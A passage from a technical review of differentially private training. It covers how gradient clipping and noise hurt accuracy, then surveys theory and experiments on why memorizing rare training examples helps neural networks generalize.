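| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Guessing among three answers gives about 33%, so the private VaultGemma learned nothing useful for this task.

In *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025), noise had a more temporary effect. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews, using three clipping thresholds and automatic clipping. The private runs had a higher validation loss than the clipping-only runs at every checkpoint, but the gap was largest after 50 or 100 steps and had narrowed by step 400. The researchers caution that clipping may still explain part of the final difference in performance.

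In theory, noise averages out if the learning rate is tiny and the number of steps is very large. At a fixed ε, however, more steps require more noise, which cancels the gain from the smaller learning rate. Some theoretical work nevertheless holds that noise affects only privacy and that clipping alone affects whether training converges. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) cites this view in support of its CIFAR-10 results, where clipping reduced how much information individual images contributed to the network and noise made no visible difference, but that experiment did not measure how much noise lowers accuracy.

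### Choosing the clipping threshold

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, put the trade-off between distortion and noise into one formula. The expected squared error of the summed gradient is

C²σ²d + |sum of everything that clipping removes|²

The nine-and-one example, with nine data points at 0 and one at 10, shows the trade-off between clipping and noise. At θ = 1, nine gradients equal 1 and the other equals −9. For C between 1 and 9, clipping shortens only the long gradient, by 9 − C, so the squared error is (9 − C)² from clipping plus C²σ² from noise. This total is smallest at C = 4.5 when σ = 1 and at C = 1.8 when σ = 2.

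This suggests that stronger privacy calls for a smaller C, but Rehn and colleagues often found the reverse. They adapted ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier pre-trained on public images, to SUN397, a set of about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene. The best C was larger at ε = 0.25 than at ε = 8. The formula assumes that the gradients are fixed, but heavy noise leaves more images unlearned, and the gradients of those images stay long. A larger C preserves more of their signal. The best C was also larger when the pre-trained model was weaker. But when the team trained all the parameters instead of about 1% of them, a large C worked best on both easy and hard tasks.

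The formula also counts a gradient that is merely too short as an error, even though a higher learning rate could correct it. It is therefore more useful for explaining the trade-off than for choosing C.

Many researchers tune the clipping threshold C without noise to save computation. Kurakin and colleagues recommend finding the smallest C that keeps accuracy close to ordinary training, then adding noise and re-tuning the learning rate. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes a similar approach for the SwiftKey phone keyboard. Without noise, thresholds below 0.001 harmed the next-word predictor and thresholds above 0.1 barely helped, so the developers chose 0.01. Rehn and colleagues' results suggest that this procedure picks too small a C when noise makes the task much harder. They found a similar pattern with automatic clipping, which behaves like a very small C. On SUN397, a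 tuned threshold beat automatic clipping by 2.7 points at ε = 0.5 and by 1 point at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, the differences were only 0.5 and 0.1 points.

### Adjusting the threshold during training

*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the clipping threshold C according to the network's weights. Every 10 to 100 steps, the method computes the singular values of one weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and fits a power law to the largest squared values. Earlier research linked the exponent of this power law to how well a network has trained. The method raises C when a smoothed version of the exponent is above 4 and lowers C when it is below 4. This uses no extra privacy budget because the method uses only parameters that DP-SGD has already made private.

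Partohaghighi and colleagues report that their method, which adjusts the clipping threshold C during training, was more accurate than DP-SGD with a fixed threshold on every image dataset they tried, including CIFAR-10 (73.9% against 71.7%) and CIFAR-100 (45.1% against 42.6%). The evidence that adjusting C caused these gains is weak. In their MNIST test at ε = 8.33, fixed thresholds from 0.25 to 4 gave between 94.1% and 94.8%, with no clear trend. Their method gave about 94.9% whatever the starting threshold, which is 0.15 points above the best fixed threshold and within the variation between runs. Without upper and lower limits on C, it did no better than a fixed C of 1. The paper's results for plain DP-SGD on MNIST also range from about 94% to 97.5% at similar ε, which is a much wider spread than the gain.

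Partohaghighi and colleagues also used the same learning-rate schedule for every method, so some of the improvement could come from the longer steps that a higher C produces. Comparing their method with fixed-C training that has its own tuned learning-rate schedule would test this.

### Which answer holds where

The damage from noise depends largely on network size and batch size, and it is the bigger problem in large networks trained with small batches. In the nine-and-one example, clipping at C = 1 leaves the loss about 0.4 above its minimum. By the plateau formula, with σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, noise adds about 0.00025 to the loss per parameter, so it does more damage than clipping in a model with more than about 1,600 parameters. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, all in one batch, that threshold rises to about 16 million. This calculation is rough because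 it ignores how noise changes the gradients that clipping acts on.

A smaller ε requires more noise, and it can also make clipping more damaging by keeping gradients long. If the number of epochs is fixed, larger batches help only up to a point. Rehn and colleagues found that at low ε the total noise over training, σ√T, hardly changed across a wide range of batch sizes, and that moderate batches could do better than very large ones because they allowed more steps.

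**The stage of training** matters too, though the evidence is less consistent. Noise slowed RoBERTa most at the start, when a clipped model still had a lot to learn. Clipping distorts the gradients more later in training. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) measured the difference between the true and clipped average gradients on two tabular datasets. The difference grew as training converged, even while the clipped average shrank. Noise also hurts late in training, when the remaining signal is weak, so either cause could explain Watson and colleagues' result that the later epochs decide the outcome.

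Clipping should matter most in long training runs with a lot of data and very large batches, which reduce the noise but not the clipping bias.

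## Why would memorizing rare examples improve accuracy on new ones?

Clipping and noise both make it harder for a network to fit unusual training images. This lowers test accuracy only if fitting those images would have helped the network classify new ones. Contrary to what classical learning theory suggests, a more recent theory holds that it would have helped, because many new images belong to rare kinds that appear only once in the training set.

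### Networks that fit their outliers

In the classical account, a good learner balances its errors on the training data against the complexity of its model. Fitting a mislabelled photograph makes the model more complex without helping it classify other photographs, so a well-tuned learner should not fit the wrong label.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) points out that deep networks do not behave this way. They typically reach 95% to 100% accuracy on their training images even when their test accuracy is only 50% to 80%, and large datasets always include some wrong labels and outliers. A standard network can even fit about 91% of ImageNet's training images when every label is random. Whatever limits these networks' complexity is too weak to stop them from fitting wrong labels.

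Feldman measures this with a memorization score. For example i in a training set S, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when training on S without example i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a rare bird correctly in 95% of training runs that include the photograph and in 20% of runs that leave it out, for a score of 0.75. An ordinary photograph of a common bird might get 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01.

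The average score over the training set equals training accuracy minus test accuracy, apart from a tiny difference because the second network trains on one example fewer. A left-out example is new to the network, so the second probability averages out to the test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. *SoK* (2023), a survey of definitions of memorization, notes that the average doesn't show which examples the network memorized. The average would be 0.24 if 24% of the examples scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or if every example scored 0.24.

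Differential privacy limits how high any example's score can be, so the value of memorization matters directly for DP-SGD.

### Useful and useless rarities

Feldman argues that the main difficulty in learning from natural data is a shortage of examples of rare kinds, more than errors in the labels.

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird" contains many species, and photographers take them from different angles, close up, in foliage or in the sky.
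2. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, and the learner does not know them in advance. In SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, a few kinds of object appear very often and most appear rarely. The same is true within a class, for example in which parts of a bus or a person are visible.
3. The learner often cannot classify a subpopulation well until it has seen at least one example of it.
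4. A training set of n examples will contain many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations. If a singleton's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its label raises test accuracy by up to about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing, because the test set will probably never contain another example.
5. A single example does not reveal how common its subpopulation is. To benefit from the useful singletons, the learner has to fit the useless ones too.

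In a simplified version of one of Feldman's cases, half of all data comes from 5,000 subpopulations that each make up 1/10,000 of the total. The other half comes from 50 million subpopulations that each make up one part in 100 million. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 1,840 singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the first group and about 5,000 from the second. The subpopulations that the first 1,840 come from make up 18.4% of new data, while those that the other 5,000 come from make up 0.005%.

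A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the 5,000 outliers and lose almost no accuracy. A learner that doesn't know them does better on average by fitting every singleton, because each has a 27% chance of being useful. Feldman notes that following standard theoretical bounds on test error would mean fitting none of the singletons, because those bounds have to hold even if every singleton is an outlier.

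### The cost of an unfitted singleton

Feldman first proves the result for the simplest case, in which every subpopulation is a single point and all labels are correct. For any learning algorithm,

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the algorithm gets wrong)

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible algorithm with the same data, which also does not know the frequencies. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that appears exactly once in the sample:

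τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point. A point with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula averages α over all points, giving more weight to those more likely to appear once. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

If the algorithm gives the wrong answer on a point, its test error includes that point's frequency. In this model, labels are independent of frequencies, so the expected frequency of any singleton is τ₁ whatever its label. Adding τ₁ for each singleton that the algorithm gets wrong gives the bound. The full theorem has similar terms for points that appear two or more times.

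Feldman's main numerical case uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items, the most common one makes up about 9% of the data. In a sample of n = 50,000:

- About 17% of the sample, or 8,500 examples, are singletons.
- The value of τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest item has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so a typical singleton is worth about five times as much as the rarest item.
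- With ten equally common classes and no way to predict a singleton's label, an algorithm that does not fit the singletons guesses wrong 90% of the time.

The best possible algorithm has an error of about 15% in this case, because about 17% of new data comes from items missing from the sample, and it can only guess their labels. An algorithm that fits no singletons loses another 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 points of accuracy, so its error is about 22%.

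The result depends on the number of subpopulations, which nobody knows for real image collections. With 5,000 subpopulations instead of 50,000, the same formulas give an accuracy loss of about 3.3 points. Keeping 50,000 subpopulations but drawing ten times as many samples also gives a loss of about 3.3 points, so more data reduces the loss quite slowly.

### What the argument assumes

Feldman proves that failing to memorize rare examples can have almost no effect on accuracy unless enough of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose n is 50,000, half the data comes from subpopulations that each appear at least 25 times on average, and the rest comes from subpopulations rarer than one part in five billion. About half the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, but ignoring all of them lowers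 accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points. Researchers have observed long tails in categories defined by people, but a network may divide up images differently.

An experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) supports the theory for whole classes. The researchers trained an image classifier on a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, using a penalty that stops memorization. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes only sometimes gained accuracy. The penalty may also have hindered ordinary learning in small classes.

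The conclusion that networks must memorize, unlike the theorem about fitting, assumes that a singleton's label can't be predicted from the rest of the data. If a network can recognise a rare bird as a bird from other birds, it can fit the photograph without memorizing it. Feldman's 7-point estimate assumes that the labels of different subpopulations are independent, so the network can only guess. This is unrealistic for images. If a network could predict 70% of singleton labels from the other examples, not memorizing would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points instead of 7. The need for memorization therefore depends on how good the network's features are, and on computation, since a simple rule that predicts the labels may exist but be too hard to find.

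**The argument holds only if fitting an example helps with the rest of its subpopulation.** Otherwise, any algorithm could change its answers on the exact training images without affecting its answers on new ones. Feldman calls this property coupling and multiplies the predicted accuracy loss from not fitting examples by its strength, from 0 to 1. Coupling is complete for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, if the subpopulations are well separated. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when examples from different subpopulations are nearly perpendicular. His example of this requires on the order of n² features for n training images, or billions for 50,000 images, which is far more than real networks use. For deep networks, the argument relies on an analogy, since their last layers behave somewhat like both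 kinds of classifier. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, therefore tests the prediction by measuring which training images affect which test images.

Fitting a rare example might also help beyond its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) studies a linear model in which each example combines several features. A model that fits all its training data can recover many of the rare features and then handle new combinations of them. This would make memorization more valuable than Feldman's theorem implies, but the proof covers only linear models.

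**Labels must be mostly correct.** Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels by multiplying the error added by not fitting each singleton by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. If a random label replaces the true one 20% of the time, the margin is at least 0.8 and the 7 points fall to no less than about 5.8. The learner should then fit every singleton's label, including the wrong ones, because it cannot tell which are wrong. In a common subpopulation, the learner can detect a wrong label from the other examples, and fitting it can hurt accuracy.

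Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current accounts of memorization do not separate unusual but valid examples from errors, although memorizing the two has very different effects. They describe tests that may distinguish the two, such as checking whether several separately trained networks agree on an example. Better tests would reduce the number of errors a learner has to fit, but the learner would still have to fit valid outliers, because a correctly labelled photograph does not show how often similar ones will appear.

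### Is fitting everything merely harmless?

Many theorists explain why networks can fit all their training data and still work well on new data, but they don't claim that the fitting helps. In their account, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to find one that also works well on new data. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) calls this the key insight from work on "benign overfitting", which proves it for simple models and small networks.

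Feldman accepts these results but argues that they do not explain why the best classifiers on so many image collections fit their training data almost perfectly. The results show that a method can fit everything and still do well, but for the problems studied, some method that does not fit everything does at least as well. Another proposed explanation is that SGD runs faster when a perfect fit is possible. Feldman replies that networks train at about the same speed either way, and that older methods such as nearest neighbours and boosting also fit everything without using SGD.

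A better private training method could in principle match the accuracy of ordinary training without fitting rare examples, if fitting them is merely harmless. If fitting them is necessary for that accuracy, some of the loss will remain whatever the method.

### Linear regression gives both answers

In linear regression, theorists can work out exactly when overfitting is necessary. Each label is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise with variance σ², and the learner has n < d examples. The true weights would have a training error of σ², so a lower training error means the model has fitted some of the noise.

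Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, prove that the best predictor does fit much of the noise. For uncorrelated features, true weights with a total squared length of 1 and small σ², its training error is about

σ⁴ / (σ² + 1 − n/d)

With twice as many features as examples and σ² = 0.01, this level of training error is about 0.0002, or a fiftieth of the noise variance. A model with training error well above this level predicts worse, by an amount at least proportional to its training error. A perfect fit is also slightly worse than the best predictor, but only by about 0.0004 in squared error. This setting has no subpopulations or long tail, but memorization plausibly helps for a related reason, since with so many features each example carries information that the others do not.

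The result assumes that the learner knows little about the true weights in advance. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, allow almost any prior knowledge and find two thresholds for the noise. Below the lower threshold, the best predictor has to fit much of the noise. Above the higher one, which is the variance of the noiseless labels, fitting much of the noise makes predictions worse. Between them, the best amount of fitting can rise and fall as the noise grows. The lower threshold shrinks when the prior knowledge is more specific, for example when the learner knows that most weights are close to zero.

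If the prior is a bell curve with variance 1 and each example measures one weight, both thresholds equal 1. The best predictor's training error is about 1% of the noise variance when that variance, σ², is 0.01, so it fits nearly all the noise. At σ² = 100 the training error rises to 99% of the noise variance, and the predictor fits almost none of the noise. Cheng and Barber place benign overfitting between these extremes.

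Image benchmarks have some features of both cases. Cheng and colleagues point out that the creators of collections such as ImageNet often left out images on which annotators disagreed. This leaves little label noise, which favours memorization. But images share much of their structure, which makes memorization less necessary. If good features act like specific prior knowledge, a network that already has them should need to memorize less. Neither paper proves anything about neural networks, so this is only an analogy.

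### Memorizing more than the label

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but a network may also store details of the images. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun et al., 2020) describes problems in which any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store such details. In one, each example is a list of, for example, 10,000 yes-or-no features. Each subpopulation fixes a few hundred of these, and the rest are random in each example. A learner that has seen only one example from a subpopulation cannot tell which features are fixed, so it has to store almost all of them to recognise the next example from that subpopulation.

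Brown and colleagues prove that with n examples of d features each, the model must contain a constant fraction of all nd bits. They count only information that would be new to someone who already knew the true distribution, so this information is about the particular training examples. The theorem does not show that an attacker could extract it efficiently, but in experiments on artificial data, simple attacks on logistic regression and neural networks recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

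Like Feldman's example with independent labels, these proofs assume that data from one subpopulation gives no information about the others. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption. The effect also depends on the amount of data. With N equally common subpopulations and N examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons, but with somewhat more than N ln N examples there are probably none.

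*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how quickly the need for memorization falls as examples accumulate. The learner must tell points in one bell-shaped cluster from background points, and a single example of the cluster is enough to do this. With n examples of the cluster, an accurate learner must store on the order of d/n bits of irrelevant detail, and simple algorithms come close to this minimum. For d = 10,000, the minimum is roughly 10,000 bits with one example and 100 bits with 100 examples. In Brown and colleagues' problem, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2²ⁿ, which is only about 10 bits after five examples. Feldman and colleagues extend their result to long-tailed mixtures, where every cluster adds to the total and those with few examples add the most. Memorization is therefore needed even for clusters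 with more than one example, but how quickly that need falls depends on the problem.

Memorization can also be necessary without a long tail. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies problems with bowl-shaped losses and counts an example as memorized if an adversary can tell with high confidence that it was in the training set. The paper constructs a problem where, for every learner that gets within ε of the lowest possible loss, some data distribution lets the adversary identify on the order of 1/ε² training examples. The best learners need only about that many examples in total, so the adversary can identify a constant fraction of their training data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) builds on this proof to show that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct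 whole training examples, even when the number of possible examples is exponentially large. These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that ordinary image collections require the same amount of memorization.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, dispute the conclusion that memorization is necessary. They prove that for every learning algorithm there is another that does not memorize and has a comparable generalization error on any data distribution. The proof relies on randomly projecting and compressing what the algorithm learns. In this literature, generalization error usually means the gap between training loss and test loss. That gap can be small even when test loss is high, as it is for a network that guesses on every image. Their result therefore shows that a small gap does not require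 memorization, which is weaker than showing that the best test accuracy does not require it.

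## What do experiments show about memorized examples and test accuracy?

Experiments support the main prediction of Feldman's theory, that a network gets some new images right only because it memorized one particular rare training image. Memorization added a few percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, partly because of near-duplicate photographs. Other experiments reduced memorization and improved accuracy at the same time, mostly on data with many wrong labels or with networks that overfit badly.

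### Estimating memorization with thousands of networks

Measuring memorization scores directly would require leaving out each training image in turn and retraining many times to average out random differences between runs. Estimating the scores to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 runs per image, or five million runs for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, by Feldman and Zhang, estimates memorization by training many networks, each on a random 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100 they trained 4,000 networks. For any given image, about 2,800 of the networks were trained on it and the other 1,200 were not. The image's estimated memorization score is the share of the 2,800 that label it correctly minus the share of the 1,200 that do.

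The same networks can be used to estimate the influence of any training image on any test image. If 80% of the networks trained on a certain photograph classify a certain test photograph correctly, and only 50% of the others do, the estimated influence is 0.3. Feldman and Zhang also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet. With this many networks, the standard error of the estimates is at most about 0.017 on CIFAR-100 and 0.024 on ImageNet.

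The estimated scores are probably somewhat higher than the true scores for the full dataset, because they come from training sets 30% smaller, in which more images are alone in their subpopulation. If an image has one very similar image in the full training set, about 30% of the networks trained without the first image were also trained without the second.

Memorization scores depend somewhat on the network and the data. Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with three other networks on CIFAR-100 and found similar sets of memorized images. The sets differed more when the networks' accuracies differed more. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) re-ran the estimator with ResNet-18 and examined how the scores vary with the number of images, the number of classes and the network.

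### Removing the memorized images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or 410,000, had a memorization score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang trained new networks without these images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images. They suggest that removing random images does less harm because most of them are easy, so they contribute little to accuracy.

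The extra loss of 0.8 points fits the theory, but the experiment is only a rough test because it measures how much the images help as training data, which is not quite the same as how much the ability to memorize helps. A network that cannot memorize an image can still learn whatever the image shares with others, such as the texture of feathers. Removing the image takes away that benefit too, so the 3.4 points may overstate the accuracy lost by not memorizing. But the memorized group also contains mislabelled images, and removing those may improve accuracy, which would hide some of the benefit of the other images. The new networks could also still memorize any of the remaining images.

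### Test images that depend on one training image

The theory more specifically predicts that a memorized image should help the model classify the few test images from the same subpopulation. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

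| Collection | Pairs | Test images in them | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test images in these pairs depend strongly on just one training image. These training images behave like the singletons that Feldman's argument relies on.

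MNIST has almost no pairs in which memorizing a training image helps the model classify a test image. Its digits vary little, so each class probably has few subpopulations, and with about 6,000 training images per class, almost every way of writing a digit appears many times. CIFAR-100 has much more varied classes and only 500 training images for each. Its share of test images in such pairs is three times that of ImageNet, which has more than twice as many training images per class.

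To check that the pairs matter together, Feldman and Zhang removed every CIFAR-100 training image that appeared in a pair, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. They trained 100 networks with these images and 100 without them.

| CIFAR-100 test accuracy | All training images | Without the high-influence images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 test images in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

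Lower accuracy on the 888 test images accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point drop in overall accuracy. Removing these training images therefore had little effect on test images other than the few they resembled. By comparison, training on a random 70% of the data, which leaves out 15,000 images, lowered accuracy by a little under 4 points.

This comparison overstates the effect of the high-influence images, because Feldman and Zhang picked them for their effect on these same test images. Removing them would probably lower accuracy less on a fresh test set. But a fresh test set would have its own images that depend on one training image, so the share of such images should be similar.

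### The choice of thresholds

The number of pairs depends on the cut-offs. Feldman and Zhang chose 0.15 for influence because the procedure gave similar results when repeated with that value. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,095 pairs with one set of 2,000 networks and 1,062 with a separate set of 2,000, and about 82% of the pairs in each group were also in the other. Pairs found only once should mostly be near the cut-off. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a pair, since 0.15 is at least six standard errors above zero on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

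The counts miss training images that each help several test images a little, and a lower cut-off would have found more pairs. The ImageNet pairs account for only a small part of the network's accuracy. If their average influence is about 0.25, the 1,641 pairs account for about 410 correct predictions on the 50,000 test images, or 0.8 points of accuracy. Removing every memorized image lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, so most of that loss must come from weaker effects or from the general usefulness of more data.

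### Near-duplicate photographs

Some of the benefit of memorization on CIFAR-100 comes from test images that have near-copies in the training set. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person then inspected the closest matches. They found near-copies of 891 test images in CIFAR-100 and 286 in CIFAR-10. Most were the same photograph with a different crop or colour balance.

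A network that memorizes its training images makes few errors on test images that are copies of them. A ResNet-110 had an error rate of 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 test images with copies in the training set and 26.1% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in the test set with new images from the same source, which raised the error rates of six networks by an average of 2.73 percentage points but did not change their ranking.

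The 891 duplicates and the 888 test images in Feldman and Zhang's pairs are different but overlapping sets. Networks classify about 97% of the duplicates correctly, but only 72% of the images in the pairs. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always involve near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and that more than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4. The pairs below 0.4 usually show visually similar images from different sources, as the theory predicts.

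The 2.38-point loss in accuracy amounts to about 240 test images. If a fifth of the 1,015 pairs are near-duplicates with an average influence of 0.5, they would account for about 100 of those images, or roughly two-fifths of the loss. The remaining loss would still be more than one percentage point. Feldman and Zhang describe near-duplicates as particularly prominent in CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet pairs are probably cleaner evidence.

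### Where in the network memorization happens

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a faster method on CIFAR-100. They trained one ResNet-50 on all the images, froze every layer except the last, and then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the images. Training each last layer was 720 times faster than training a full network. If most of the memorization happened in the last layer, the scores should have been about the same as those from fully trained networks.

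When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network, just 38 training images had a memorization score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The new last layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the original network, although each was trained on only 70% of the images. A last layer could label an unusual image correctly without training on it because the earlier layers had already placed that image close to others of its class.

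Most of the memorization therefore happens in the layers that compute the features. This complicates the analogy between deep networks and nearest-neighbour or linear classifiers, which store or fit exceptions on top of fixed features, because fitting a rare image in a deep network changes the features. The shortcut still produced 457 high-influence pairs, but the images in most pairs did not look alike.

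### Memorized errors

Images with scores close to 1 include mislabelled and ambiguous images as well as rare but valid ones, and memorizing a wrong label could mislead the network on similar new images. Whether it does depends on the task. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and by step 4,000 they gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems. They then memorized the wrong answers but still got nearly every new problem right. This result may not carry over to photographs, because their categories don't follow an exact rule as addition does.

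In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) found in one experiment that memorized examples can both harm and help accuracy. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs and measured memorization as how much better a model matches an image to its caption when the pair was in its training data. The most memorized pairs often had wrong or imprecise captions. They then removed the most memorized pairs, retrained the model, and tested how accurately a simple classifier using the model's features could label ImageNet images.

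Removing up to 100 of the most memorized pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, improved accuracy sharply. The gain gradually disappeared as more pairs were removed, and somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, accuracy became worse than when random pairs were removed. On 75,000 examples from a second collection, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most memorized pairs mainly have bad captions, which lower accuracy, and that the next most memorized are unusual but valid examples, which raise it.

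### Language tasks

Removing memorized examples also lowers test accuracy on text tasks, but by less. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, adapted DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used a single trained model, rather than thousands, to estimate how much its prediction on an example would change if that example had slightly less weight in training. They chose this score because it also let them identify which words in an example the model had to memorize.

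On the film reviews, removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The difference is only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, but removing memorized examples also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on the other two tasks and on a sample of CIFAR-10. The effect may be small because DistilBERT had already learned a lot about language, and Zheng and Jiang trained only its last layers.

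Zheng and Jiang also checked whether the memorized sentences are unusual, which Feldman and Zhang had judged only by eye. The film reviews have a label for each phrase and each whole sentence. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence are positive, but the share is 36% in the tenth of negative sentences with the highest memorization scores and 15% in the tenth with the lowest. One highly memorized review begins by praising a film's "tremendous promise" and ends by condemning it.

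### Combining rare items

The October 2025 study *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proved that memorizing rare features helps a linear model with new combinations of features, and also tested the idea on neural networks. The researchers gave each network three images at a time, mostly MNIST digits, and trained it to predict the sum. Small digits were much more common than large ones. Across 32,000 training samples, 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 appeared 955 times.

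The researchers then added ten handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in exactly one training sample. Every test sample contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training, so the network had to recall two values it had seen once and add them. The researchers also trained some networks with strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, to prevent memorization.

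| How the network handles the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the three outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that processed each image separately did well without weight decay and 5 to 16 times worse with it. The network that mixed the images from the start failed with or without weight decay, so memorization helped only when the design let the network reuse what it had memorized.

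The difference between memorizing and not memorizing is less clear-cut than the researchers' labels imply. If the loss is the squared error, as in the paper's linear experiments, guessing the average value for both characters would give a loss of about 15. The networks with weight decay had a far lower loss, so they had also memorized the characters, only less precisely. Weight decay also raised the average training loss from 0.001 or less to between 0.02 and 0.05 in the three networks that worked. Ten badly fitted samples among 32,000 would add only about 0.003 to the average, so weight decay must have worsened the fit to ordinary digits too.

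The test also reused the exact character images from training. It shows that networks can combine stored items, but not that storing one drawing of a character helps them recognise another drawing of it, which is the benefit Feldman's theory depends on. The paper notes that memorization can hurt such combinations when rare features are mislabelled or occur with misleading ones.

### Memorizing the exceptions to a shortcut

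*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies misleading features. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A network can label the majority by the background and memorize the few cows on sand. Its training loss is then close to zero, so training does not push it to learn what a cow looks like. Bayat and colleagues prove that this happens in a linear model when each example has enough random details of its own for the model to memorize it. Without such details, the same training makes the model learn to recognize the animal.

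Their remedy, memorization-aware training, gives an example more weight when networks that did not train on it predict it incorrectly. The table compares this method with ordinary training on four datasets. A group is a combination such as water birds photographed on land, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, memorization-aware | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, memorization-aware |
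|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

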